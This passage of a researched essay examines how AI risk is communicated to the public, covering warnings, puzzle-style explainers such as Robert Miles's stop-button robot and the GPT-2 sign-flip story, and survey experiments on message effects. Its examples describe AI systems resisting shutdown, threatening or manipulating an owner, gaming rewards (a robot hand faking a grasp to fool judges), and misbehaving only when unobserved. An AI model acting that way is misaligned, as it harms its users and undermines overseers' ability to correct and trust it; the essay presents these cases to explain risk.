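The last objection is that the public will stop listening. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes people less reliable predictors. Serazio makes a similar point by opening with a description of public alarm in March 2023 that could pass for September 2026.

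The audience for these warnings has grown so far. Coxon's warning got about 25 times as many views as Leike's had two years earlier, so the earlier warnings didn't stop people from hearing it. But an actual incident had happened in between, and without it the public might have been indifferent again. Concern about extinction was lower in late 2024 than in early 2023, as one would expect if people tire of a warning when nothing happens.

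Even if a speaker is right to give a 10 percent chance of extinction, humanity will very probably survive, and most listeners will then conclude that the speaker was wrong. Defenders of the year 2000 repairs could at least point to a date and a list of systems. AI campaigners can make narrower predictions that people can check sooner, for instance that agents will break out of tests more often as they grow more capable.

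### When fear fits the danger

All four objections concern the effects of warnings. A different defence of warnings is that people ought to be afraid if the danger is real, whatever the consequences. Futrelle (2026) gives the popular version in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*: "Be afraid, and regulate". Philosophers call an emotion fitting when its object really is the way the emotion presents it, as grief fits a loss. By this standard, fear of AI is fitting if AI really is dangerous.

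1. Fear fits anything that seriously threatens a person or what the person cares about.
2. Advanced AI is such a threat.
3. It is permissible to help people see a serious threat to them.
4. An honest description of this one will frighten many people.
5. So a speaker may describe it honestly, knowing and even intending that it will frighten them.

The first premise doesn't require the harm to be certain, or even likely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) imagines the head of safety at Boeing telling passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Those passengers could reasonably be frightened. But how much fear is reasonable depends on the odds, so terror that fits a 10 percent chance would be excessive for a chance of one in a million.

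The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which experts dispute. The third is hard to reject when applied to an adult who can act on the information or would want to know it, but it is weaker for a child who comes across a trailer. The fourth covers only the fear that the facts produce. Ominous music or a picture of a burning city can add more fear, which the argument doesn't justify because the evidence doesn't warrant it.

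Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that fear is permissible. Fully justified fear can still lead people to build a hydrogen bomb. A campaigner who wants a law therefore needs separate evidence that fear will help to get it passed.

A speaker who is uncertain has to convey that uncertainty. Hubinger did so in part, by calling his figure a personal estimate and saying that there was no plan yet to solve alignment for superintelligence. Coxon wrote that AI "could" kill everyone, which left readers to guess whether the chance was 50 percent or very small. Axios notes that in a laboratory "10 percent" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while outsiders hear it as they would a failure rate for aircraft. No one has measured such a rate for superintelligence, so an honest speaker would say that the figure is a judgment and that other experts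 put it far lower or higher.

A doctor who sees a shadow on a scan and thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is cancer shouldn't tell the patient that he is dying or that everything is fine. She should tell him the odds, which will probably frighten him, and book another test. People who reassure the public about AI while privately believing there is a 10 percent chance of disaster make the same mistake as a doctor who says everything is fine.

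## AI risk explained as a puzzle

Some people who explain AI risk start with a machine that did something odd, or a question that sounds easy, and bring up the danger as they explain it. Gardner introduced his cipher in much the same way, but he only had to make it interesting, while someone explaining AI risk also has to give people a fair idea of how serious the problem is.

### How to stop a robot

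Robert Miles, a British video maker, has been explaining AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. In a 2017 video for the channel Computerphile, he describes a robot fetching its owner a cup of tea. The robot's only goal is to get the tea, and a baby is in its way. The owner reaches for the stop button, and the robot fights her off. The puzzle is how she should have built it.

Most viewers will have an answer ready, and Miles shows why the obvious ones fail. With made-up points, the reasoning goes like this.

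1. The robot gets 100 points for making tea and none for shutting down. It can't make tea when it is off, so it keeps her away from the button.
2. She gives it 100 points for shutting down as well. Pressing a button is quicker than making tea, so the robot presses its own button as soon as she turns it on.
3. She changes the rule so that only her own presses count. Now the quickest way for the robot to get its points is to make her press the button, perhaps by frightening her.

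Each answer explains one failure and uncovers another, which gives the viewer a reason to keep watching. The danger is there from the first step, but it looks like a design mistake that anyone could fix. By the third step, the robot has a reason to threaten its owner, although nobody made it hostile. The viewer can also see that the problem isn't specific to making tea, since a robot with almost any goal does better if it stays on. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with different goals to pursue the same sub-goals. A viewer who follows the puzzle learns why "just switch it off" may not work, which a one-sentence warning about extinction can't teach.

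### A mistake with a minus sign

The second example really happened. *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* (Writer, 2024) is the script of a cartoon for the YouTube channel Rational Animations. ("Writer" is the pen name of one of its two authors.) The script opens with an OpenAI researcher who made a typing mistake in 2019 and created an "evil AI" obsessed with sex.

Most people are fairly sure that a typing mistake would make a program crash or print nonsense, and the opening contradicts this. The explanation comes from OpenAI's paper on the experiment, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019).

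1. GPT-2, an early language model, continued whatever text people gave it. OpenAI wanted continuations that people liked, so it paid people to rate samples and told them to give very low ratings to anything sexually explicit.
2. The researchers trained the model to earn high ratings. They also penalized it for straying too far from ordinary English, because otherwise it might have found gibberish that happened to score well.
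3. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the worst text now earned the most. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug affected the penalty too, and the text stayed fluent.
4. The model moved towards whatever the raters disliked most. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when the training had finished.

The "evil" in the first sentence is a joke, and the explanation replaces it with something more worrying than a program that writes dirty stories. The system got very good at the opposite of what its makers wanted, and the people who could see this happening had no way to stop it. But nobody was hurt, and the researchers fixed the bug. To see a serious risk here, a viewer has to accept that something similar could happen to a far more capable system, and that its makers might not notice in time. The story makes this easier to imagine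 but is not evidence of how likely it is.

### An essay, a game, a list and a shop

Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a long illustrated essay on his blog Wait But Why, presents AI risk as a puzzle. In one story, a small company builds a machine that practises writing friendly notes by hand. A month after the company briefly connects it to the internet, everyone on Earth is dead and the machine is still writing notes. Urban then explains how that could have happened. The extinction alarms readers and also makes them curious about its cause.

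In *Universal Paperclips* (2017), a browser game by Frank Lantz, the player causes the disaster. The game is based on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The player starts with a button that makes one clip, then sells clips, buys machines and gains computing power, and can cure cancer to win people's trust. Later the player takes control of humanity with hypnotic drones and turns the planet, then the universe, into paperclips. New options keep appearing, and most players will want to see what the next one does. The game doesn't interrupt them with warnings, and they learn from their own behaviour how someone can pursue a number without thinking about anything else.

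Other explainers collect real examples of odd AI behavior. Since 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of AI systems that met their stated goals in ways their designers didn't intend. It includes the boat that went in circles, a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, and simulated creatures that grew very tall and fell over when researchers bred them for speed. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment it called Project Vend. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

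The shop is as funny as the boat, but it illustrates a different problem. The boat's program was good at pursuing a goal its makers had specified badly, while Claude was mostly bad at running a shop. A reader could reasonably conclude from the blazer that AI is too confused to be dangerous. People who tell such stories need to choose ones whose explanation is the problem they want the public to understand.

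### What a dollar buys

Donors pay for many of these videos, so people have tried to work out which are worth the money. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, estimated how much viewing time each channel got for its spending. They then adjusted the time for three things: how valuable the audience is, how well the video gets its message across, and how closely that message matches what the donor wants people to hear. The formula is

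adjusted minutes = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment,

and dividing the result by the cost gives adjusted minutes per dollar.

An audience drawn at random from the world's population has a weight of 1. Miles's audience got a weight of 12, and Rational Animations' audience got 4. Fidelity is measured against an average Miles video. Alignment ranges from −1, for the opposite of the donor's message, to 1.

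By this measure, good channels delivered roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and a Super Bowl advertisement about 8. Abramovitch and Chen did not weight these two figures, which makes the channels look better by comparison. They put the Super Bowl figure at 24 when they weighted it for its mostly American audience. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators*, an advertisement for a training programme, uses a simpler average of about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar, which is still far more than the alternatives.

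Video makers objected to the inputs. Abramovitch and Chen had credited Miles with 31.6 million minutes for $1 million, a cost that assumed ten years of work at $100,000 a year. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000, and that they had left out his Computerphile videos, which account for most of his viewing time. He estimated that they had understated his cost-effectiveness by a factor of 12 to 15. Most of this gap comes from the missing videos, but some of it depends on whether unpaid work counts as a cost. Michaël Trazzi, who posts short clips on TikTok, said their figure for his viewing time was too low by a factor of ten.

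The ranking also depends on whether one counts minutes or views. A reader who counted views found that Trazzi's clips came first, with 217 views per dollar against 36 for the runner-up. He argued that the first minute someone spends on a subject has much more effect than the hundredth. Abramovitch replied that hardly anyone acts on a one-minute video. Both claims are plausible, but neither had measured what viewers did afterwards.

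The weights are even less certain. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a high weight after asking about 50 people which AI safety video makers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. He asked mostly people at two San Francisco gatherings that attract AI safety researchers, so this was a poor survey of the public but a reasonable place to look for recruits. Three people told him that they work in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is the best evidence here that an explainer can recruit researchers, though nobody knows how many people watched without changing careers, or would have entered the field anyway. Abramovitch and Chen also have an interest in the subject because, as Chen says in his introduction, his organization, Manifund, funds such videos and Abramovitch helps choose its grants.

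Viewing time measures attention and can be a bad guide to whether viewers act. The "17-second trick" video from the channel Siliconversations, which urged viewers to email their representatives, led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. A Rational Animations video made with the same campaign group, ControlAI, got 1.4 million views and apparently produced fewer emails. The entire Siliconversations video was about sending the email. The share of a video spent on the request may affect action more than the puzzle or cartoon that attracts viewers.

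### AI 2027 as a film

*We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video about *AI 2027* by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is part puzzle and part warning. The presenter, Aric Floyd, tells the scenario as a story, so curiosity about what happens next keeps people watching until the frightening part. In a comment on Chana Messinger and Aric Floyd's launch post, *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, one viewer who had already read the scenario said the film moved them more.

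Messinger (2025), in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos*, reports that the film got 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million hours of viewing. Including staff time, it cost about $160,000, or 11 cents per hour watched. Messinger and Floyd (2026), in *New Video*, report more than 10 million views by March 2026. A video on the rival channel Species got 8 million views in three weeks, according to *Should other EA cause areas try to copy the recent success*.

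On average, people watched 29 percent of the film, or about ten minutes. At most 29 percent of views, about 2.6 million, can therefore have covered the whole film, including the advice at the end on what to do. Messinger says her team has no good data on who is watching or whether anyone behaves differently afterwards, and that it had not decided what it wanted viewers to do. She guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organization's website.

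The team's next film opened with a strange real event from 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started calling itself "MechaHitler". The film drew 2.7 million views, less than a third of the first film's total, but people watched a larger share of it, 35 percent on average. The films also differed in subject and length, and the first had been out for three months longer, so these results may not come from one telling a story and the other posing a puzzle. Messinger also thinks people were more inclined to share the first film.

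Some viewers called both films alarmist. Matt Reardon complained instead that the first made no argument. A story can show how a disaster might happen without giving the audience a reason to think it likely. Messinger and Floyd seem to have felt something similar, because their third film goes through a whole argument for worrying about loss of control, based on Yudkowsky and Soares's book. One commenter praised the film but thought it might be too technical for a general audience.

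### What researchers liked to read

An explanation for people who build AI systems can assume much more knowledge. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Vael Gates and Collin Burns (2022) picked 28 machine-learning researchers at random from people with papers at three leading conferences, and had them read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each piece from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

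Overall, researchers liked Jacob Steinhardt's piece most, followed by those of Gates, Sam Bowman, John Schulman, Stuart Russell, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith. Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, wrote a series about how AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and it came first on all three questions. Carlsmith, a philosopher, argued directly that AI might seek power and cause an existential catastrophe. Researchers liked his piece least and found it the least informative. They generally preferred technical pieces by people in their own field. Several disliked philosophical arguments or an emphasis on fear, and asked for evidence instead of speculation.

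The average score for liking was 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, each with a standard error of 0.2. This gap could easily be chance. A reader calculated in the discussion under the post that a gap at least this large would appear about 29 percent of the time if the two were equally popular. The same researchers read every piece in a set order, so an early piece could affect how they took a later one. They could also see the names attached to the pieces, and may have trusted people they had heard of. One of the pieces was a talk by Gates, who was running the study.

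A larger problem is that nobody asked whether the readings had changed anyone's mind. Only part of Steinhardt's last post deals with AI risk, so a reader could enjoy the series and be no more worried than before. One commenter on the Gates and Burns study observed that an article about something else could have won. Another thought that gentler introductions might persuade more people but lead them to work on topics less relevant to existential safety, which would be a poor result for a recruiter. Researchers who start with a mild technical question may also reach the harder ones on their own a year later. Gates and Burns collected no evidence on either possibility. ChatGPT was only a month old when they published, so researchers today may have different tastes.

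Later evidence suggests that many experts had never heard of the basic ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. According to the summary, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, though a table in the same paper implies that about 37 percent knew at least a little about it. By either figure, most of these experts knew less about it than someone who has watched the robot-and-tea example.

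The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that communicators should start by explaining the concepts. This may be good advice, but worried people have more reason to read about AI safety, so their worry could have come before their familiarity. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

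### Slogans and explanations

The best argument for explaining the problem in detail is that people who understand only half of it may draw a dangerous conclusion. Suppose a woman wants to persuade a friend that AI may soon be extremely powerful, and that building it in a hurry would be dangerous. The first point is much easier to grasp. If the friend accepts it but misses the second, he may decide that his own country should build AI first. Something similar happened after 1945, when Americans learned how terrible the bomb was and came to support building a bigger one. The slogan "AI is the most important technology ever" is risky for the same reason. "AI is dangerous" is not much safer, because people tend to think dangerous things are powerful and worth having.

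Explaining how an AI system could turn on its own makers weakens the case for getting one before others do. Being first is not much of an advantage if the system will fight whoever owns it.

Detail also protects people from false reassurance. If chatbots misbehave often for a few years, and then companies train them better and the incidents stop, people who have learned only that AI misbehaves will think the problem is over. Understanding how training works would let them ask whether the systems now have the goals their makers intended, or have learned to misbehave only when nobody will notice.

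However, a slogan reaches people who will never sit through an explanation, and passing a law requires their support too. Explainers of AI risk also often send readers to several other essays before the argument makes sense, which loses curious readers as well as indifferent ones. A sensible compromise is to explain one mechanism completely, as Miles does, and leave the rest for later.

### Does a puzzle make the danger look harmless?

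Every example in this approach has a comic side, and critics could fairly say that people will remember the joke rather than the risk. The comments on the cartoon *The True Story of How GPT-2 Became Maximally Lewd* quickly turned into an argument about whether lewdness is bad. Yet one commenter thought it showed very well that misalignment can happen in real life and that people should be concerned about it. We can't infer from one fan's comment what most viewers thought, but it shows that someone can laugh at the cartoon and still take its point.

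The main difficulty is that the stories are about failures somebody noticed, in systems too weak to do much damage, so the audience may infer that AI failures are always obvious and easy to fix. Explainers can correct this by including some failures that fooled people. In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge videos of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding it. This puzzle is as short and odd as the others, but it shows that human approval can be a bad test. Explainers also have to be as open about uncertain forecasts as people who give warnings have to be. If they leave the forecasts out, they avoid alarming people by telling them too little.

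The other worry is that presenting AI as a puzzle makes it attractive to build. The skills needed to study a system's failures are also useful for making it more powerful, and some of the people a good explainer attracts will probably end up improving products. But frightening messages can attract builders too. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both warned in public about superhuman AI before they helped found OpenAI in 2015. Explainers can at least steer recruits toward safety by making the unsolved safety problem the interesting part. Miles's viewers come away wondering how to build a robot that will let its owner switch it off, and making the robot faster or cleverer would make that puzzle harder.

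## Experiments that tested AI messages on the public

Since 2023, several teams have run experiments to try to isolate the effect of a message about AI, which viewing figures and polls can't do. Most used warnings and some used good news, but none set out to compare a warning with a puzzle.

### Before and after a warning

The simplest test is to question people, show them a warning, and question them again. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes an early example from 2023, in which Alexia Georgiadis gave 500 Americans and Dutch people one news item each. The items included a CNN video headlined "Hawking: A.I. could be end of human race". Before and after seeing their item, people listed three events that might cause human extinction within a century and estimated the chance that AI would cause it. Their average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 percent, and about 40 percent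 of them moved AI up their list or added it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, says that more than 90 percent of people didn't mention AI or robots when it asked them to list existential risks. Yet in the Monmouth poll of January 2023, most Americans said they were worried about an existential threat from AI. Many people who say they are worried when a pollster raises the subject may never think of it otherwise.

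This study had no control group. People who read a warning and are then asked the same question again can easily guess which answer the researchers want. Georgiadis also didn't check whether the higher estimates lasted.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used a similar design to test whether reading that AI systems "think" and "make decisions" changes people's views of AI. They gave 718 Americans neutral explanations of AI in either humanlike or plainer wording, and the wording made little or no difference. To check that reading could change anyone's views in a single session, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. One excerpt warned that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

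Bayes factors measure the strength of the evidence here. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times more probable if people's views changed than if they didn't. After reading the Doomsday packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000. They also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a factor of about 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether their views changed about humans losing control of AI.

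That is surprising for a packet about catastrophe, but the choice of questions may explain it. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues used one set of statements about control before the reading and another afterwards, and everyone saw the two sets in the same order. If the second set was harder to agree with, it could have hidden a real rise in worry. The questions about safety testing had the same weakness. The question about society was identical both times, so that result is the most reliable. The 718 people who read neutral explanations answered the same questions in the same order, so comparing their changes with those of the Doomsday readers would remove the problem. Hou and colleagues analysed the Doomsday readers separately, but they have published the data, so someone else could make the comparison.

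If the drop in confidence about testing is real, it could be a problem for campaigners, because safety tests are among the remedies they most often propose. A warning that makes people doubt the tests lowers response efficacy. The atomic scientists had a similar problem after they convinced people that no defence would work.

### Fear, hope and a mixture

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, ran a larger experiment for her dissertation and summarized it on the Effective Altruism Forum. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. One was a control, and the other three each read a different article saying that future AI could lead to catastrophe if criminals misused it or people lost control of it. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

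The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Among readers of the fear article, 9 percent rated the existential risk "extremely high", the top of a seven-point scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. The fear article also cut the share who rated the risk "extremely low" to a third of the control group's.

The results for policy were different. All three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI. Support was highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles could easily have been due to chance. An automated summary on the forum nevertheless included the claim that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". The fear article produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

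Persuading people to support a pause may take different arguments from persuading them to support a regulator. Readers who learn that researchers are making progress on safety have a reason to want a regulator that requires companies to use their work, but less reason to want development stopped. Consistent with this, Johanna found that people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause.

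Johanna found that people who felt more fear were also more likely to support regulation, yet surprisingly the fear article didn't win more support. She thinks this is partly because readers of the hope article had more confidence that regulation would work, and partly because readers found the fear article less believable. The first explanation agrees with the fear research, in which better advice did more than extra fear. But Johanna couldn't assign feelings at random, and someone who already feared AI would probably have felt more afraid while reading and supported regulation whichever article they read.

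The hope article also described remedies, which the fear article didn't, so the experiment can't separate the effect of hope from the effect of describing remedies. A commenter from the Existential Risk Observatory pointed out that because there was only one article per tone, some other feature of an article could explain its results. Johanna asks readers to be cautious because she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

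The fear article and the hope article each made people slightly more likely to say they would look for more information about AI risk and talk about it in the next six months. People who felt strong fear or hope were also more likely to report these intentions. A puzzle might also make people want to look things up, but Johanna didn't test one.

In May 2024 other researchers tested the effect of good and bad news about AI itself on about 3,000 Americans. Some read a short mock news article about AI's benefits for jobs, health care, safety and education. Others read a gloomy article about the same subjects, which warned, for example, that students might never learn to write. The rest read only a definition of AI. On a seven-point scale, the gloomy article worsened people's expectations of AI by 0.80 points, while the cheerful one improved them by 0.40.

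The gloomy article also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, and the cheerful one didn't lower it, so a campaigner who wants regulation doesn't have to mention extinction. But the gloomy article made people less confident that science can solve problems, which could hurt a campaigner who wants money for safety research. The researchers dropped anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article. This rule couldn't apply to the control group, which had no article, so the groups may have differed in patience as well as in what they read.

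Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) found a similar effect of good news in Germany. They had 862 people read a news-style article about AI that stressed either risk or progress, and those who read about progress trusted AI more.

### Do extinction headlines distract people?

Some critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group saw five headlines about existential risks, each with an opening paragraph. Another saw five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third saw five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the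 writing would be similar across the three topics.

The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If those headlines distracted people from present harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen too.

| Effect of existential-risk headlines on ratings of present harms | Change | Scale |
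|---|---|---|
| AI can cause them (first experiment) | up 0.18 | 1 to 5 |
| AI can cause them (third) | up 0.12 | 1 to 5 |
| They are likely (second) | up 0.36 | 1 to 10 |
| They are likely (third) | up 0.07 | 1 to 10 |
| They would have a large impact (second) | down 0.42 | 1 to 10 |
| They would have a large impact (third) | up 0.11 | 1 to 10 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance across the three experiments, so they used a stricter significance threshold than the usual 5 percent. Only the first result in the table met it, and that effect was in the opposite direction from distraction.

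The second experiment found a drop of 0.42, as the critics would expect, and the result only just failed the stricter test. But the third experiment, which was larger, found a slight rise. Its p-value implies a plausible range of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which excludes a drop of 0.42, so the earlier drop was probably due to chance.

When Hoes announced this result on social media, she called worries about extinction "sci-fi doom." The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects strongly to that phrase and adds that any bias Hoes had ran against her finding.

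The experiments are good evidence about what individuals believe just after reading a few headlines. They can't show whether discussion of extinction takes legislative time or newspaper space away from present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The first experiment also included a petition for responsible AI development, but the published article gives results only for beliefs.

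Even people who had just read about existential risks thought them less likely than present harms, though they expected both to have about the same impact if they happened. In the terms of fear research, the message was weak on susceptibility, which is how likely people think a threat is to affect them.

### Eighteen messages on six themes

If extinction seems remote, campaigners could warn about more immediate harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction.

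The study used best-worst scaling. Each person answered 15 questions, and in each one picked the most and least compelling of four messages. This method makes people choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time often give nearly all of them high marks. There were 18 messages in total, so each person saw each message about three times on average.

A smaller made-up example shows how the scoring works. Suppose there are four messages, and a woman answers four questions that each include three of them.

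| Messages shown | Most compelling | Least compelling |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs, children, weapons | Jobs | Weapons |
| Jobs, children, extinction | Jobs | Extinction |
| Jobs, weapons, extinction | Jobs | Extinction |
| Children, weapons, extinction | Children | Extinction |

A message's score is the number of times she chose it as most compelling, minus the number of times she chose it as least compelling, divided by the number of times she saw it. Jobs gets 3 ÷ 3 = 1, children 1 ÷ 3 = 0.33, weapons −1 ÷ 3 = −0.33, and extinction −3 ÷ 3 = −1. (Researchers often fit a statistical model instead of counting, but the idea is the same.)

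These scores add up to zero because every message appears equally often, so some message has to score below zero, however persuasive they all are. The scores show which message the woman in the example prefers, but not whether any message would get her to act. Her scores would be the same whether she was ready to sign a petition about all four dangers or about none of them.

In the real study, messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action from the general public", but their data show only that people found those messages less compelling than the others. Participants didn't sign or write anything, and the study had no control group that went without messages.

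Within the study's jobs and children themes, messages that stressed risk did better than messages that told a story or appealed to what other people think. The messages that did best warned about harms closer to people's everyday lives. The study compares themes, so it doesn't show that campaigners should give up fear.

Jobs ranked first, but that may also matter less than it seems. In focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected that worry with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who reads that AI threatens her job might sign up for an evening course rather than write to her representative.

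Three messages is also a very small sample for judging a theme. The mental health theme scored badly largely because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average rose to zero. A better message about extinction might have raised that theme's average too.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the low score for extinction partly by terror management theory, arguing that people avoid messages that remind them of death. They acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of this for AI, and the 2015 meta-analysis of fear appeals found no clear support for the theory's predictions about mentioning death. Their own results don't fit the theory well either. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which also kill people, did better than messages about extinction. The theme of children came second, even though it reminded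 people in the focus groups of two teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. The ranking can be explained at least as well by people feeling less susceptible to extinction, since parents can picture a chatbot harming their child.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is also a campaign strategy. Its lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI. The plan is to use everyday worries to win laws, such as compulsory safety tests and outside audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign might win only age limits on chatbots. They also cite *The Day After* as a film that mobilized the public, although surveys at the time found no sign of a new movement.

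An independent study gives partial support to their ranking. *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes* (2025) reports the fears about AI that 330 Americans described. The most common was fewer jobs, with 144 mentions, followed by irresponsible use with 66 and misinformation with 55. AI becoming uncontrollable ranked fourth of twelve with 49, and weaker social connections came last with 11. Participants didn't have to choose between ready-made messages, but naming a fear is even weaker evidence that someone will act on it than calling a message compelling.

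Both studies also predate the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A message about loss of control might do better now that there is a real incident to describe.

### Interest and explanation

None of these studies tried to make people curious. The nearest evidence on interest comes from a telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) analysed the survey with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which an arrow from one answer to another means that the probability of the second depends on the first. A computer searched for the arrows that best fitted the data, within limits they set. The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in one answer each of the others could explain. These shares overlap, so they can add up to more than 100 percent.

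Interest in AI explained 70 percent of the variation in whether people had heard of the European Union's planned AI rules. About 7 percent of people with no interest in AI had heard of them, compared with 40 percent of those who were very interested. But interest explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in whether people wanted legal requirements for AI. Opinions of the EU rules explained 33 percent of that variation, and voting intentions explained 13 percent.

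About 90 percent of people wanted legal requirements, which left little variation to explain. Fear made more difference to how strict people wanted the rules to be. Among those who strongly agreed that AI might become uncontrollable, 48 percent thought the EU rules weren't strict enough, compared with about 15 percent of those who disagreed. Cremaschi and colleagues also mention trust in institutions when they discuss support for regulation, but the survey they used didn't measure it.

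The survey suggests that interested people learn more about regulation but are no keener on it. But like the study of science curiosity, it measured interest that people already had. Some of the interested people were probably enthusiasts, since only 25 percent of the very interested saw AI mainly as a risk, compared with 66 percent of people with no interest. An explainer for people who already like reading about AI may therefore reach optimists.

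A pilot study by Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, came closest to testing explanation against alarm. He gave each of four short texts to 25 Americans. One listed experts who are worried about AI, and another offered an analogy for superintelligence. The third explained that AI systems take their goals literally, using the boat race and the paused game of Tetris as examples. The last told a story in which people gradually lose control. Readers then said how much the text had changed their concern about AI and their support for regulation.

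The story did best on both questions, and the explanation did worst. On Wilson's scoring, the average change in concern was 1.88 for the story and 1.24 for the explanation. The differences between the four texts could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.18 for concern), and 20 of the 100 readers were Wilson's friends and relatives. The explanation also was not a good puzzle. It began by defining AI as a "rational agent" and reached the boat only after several more definitions, so readers had no strange result to wonder about. The pilot gives explainers a reason to doubt that examples alone will worry people, but it provides almost no evidence about curiosity.

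### The missing experiment

There doesn't seem to be any published experiment that compares curiosity with fear in messages about AI. It wouldn't be hard to design one.

The researchers would start with a few real incidents, such as the boat race, GPT-2's reversed reward, the robot hand that only seemed to hold a ball, and the attack on Hugging Face. They would write each one up as a warning and as a puzzle, keeping the facts and length the same. Using several incidents would avoid relying on one article per tone. Half the readers of each version would also get the same paragraph of advice, which would ask them to write to their representative about a particular bill and honestly describe what letters can achieve. This makes four groups, and a fifth would read about something else.

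Before giving the answer to the puzzle, the researchers would ask readers how curious and how frightened they felt, since a puzzle that makes nobody curious can't test curiosity. They should also ask what readers already know, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) did at a Harvard book talk, because someone who has heard about the boat won't wonder why it went in circles.

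They would then measure several outcomes:

- comprehension: readers explain the failure and spot the same mistake in a case they haven't seen;
- perceived risk: they rate severity and susceptibility separately;
- credibility: they say how far they trust the writer;
- policy support: they say whether they favour a particular law, including what it would cost;
- costly action: they can give part of their payment to a safety charity, or write a letter that the researchers post and count.

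A month later, the researchers would repeat the questions and ask whether people had read or done anything about AI since. They should say in advance which outcome matters most, because with this many measures at least one will probably look significant by chance.

An experiment comparing two sensible messages would need a lot of people, because the difference between them is likely to be smaller than the difference between either one and no message. Fear appeals in the 2015 meta-analysis had an average d of only 0.14 among the general population, so the researchers might plan for a difference of 0.10.

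The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d².

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for ruling out chance. The 0.842 gives the experiment 80 percent power, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of size d if it exists. The formula multiplies by 2 because both groups' averages contain random error. With d = 0.10, it gives 2 × 7.85 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people in each group.

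The same formula shows what the existing experiments could detect, if their groups were about equal in size.

| Experiment | People in each group | Smallest d it had an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 25 | 0.79 |
| Johanna | about 300 | 0.23 |
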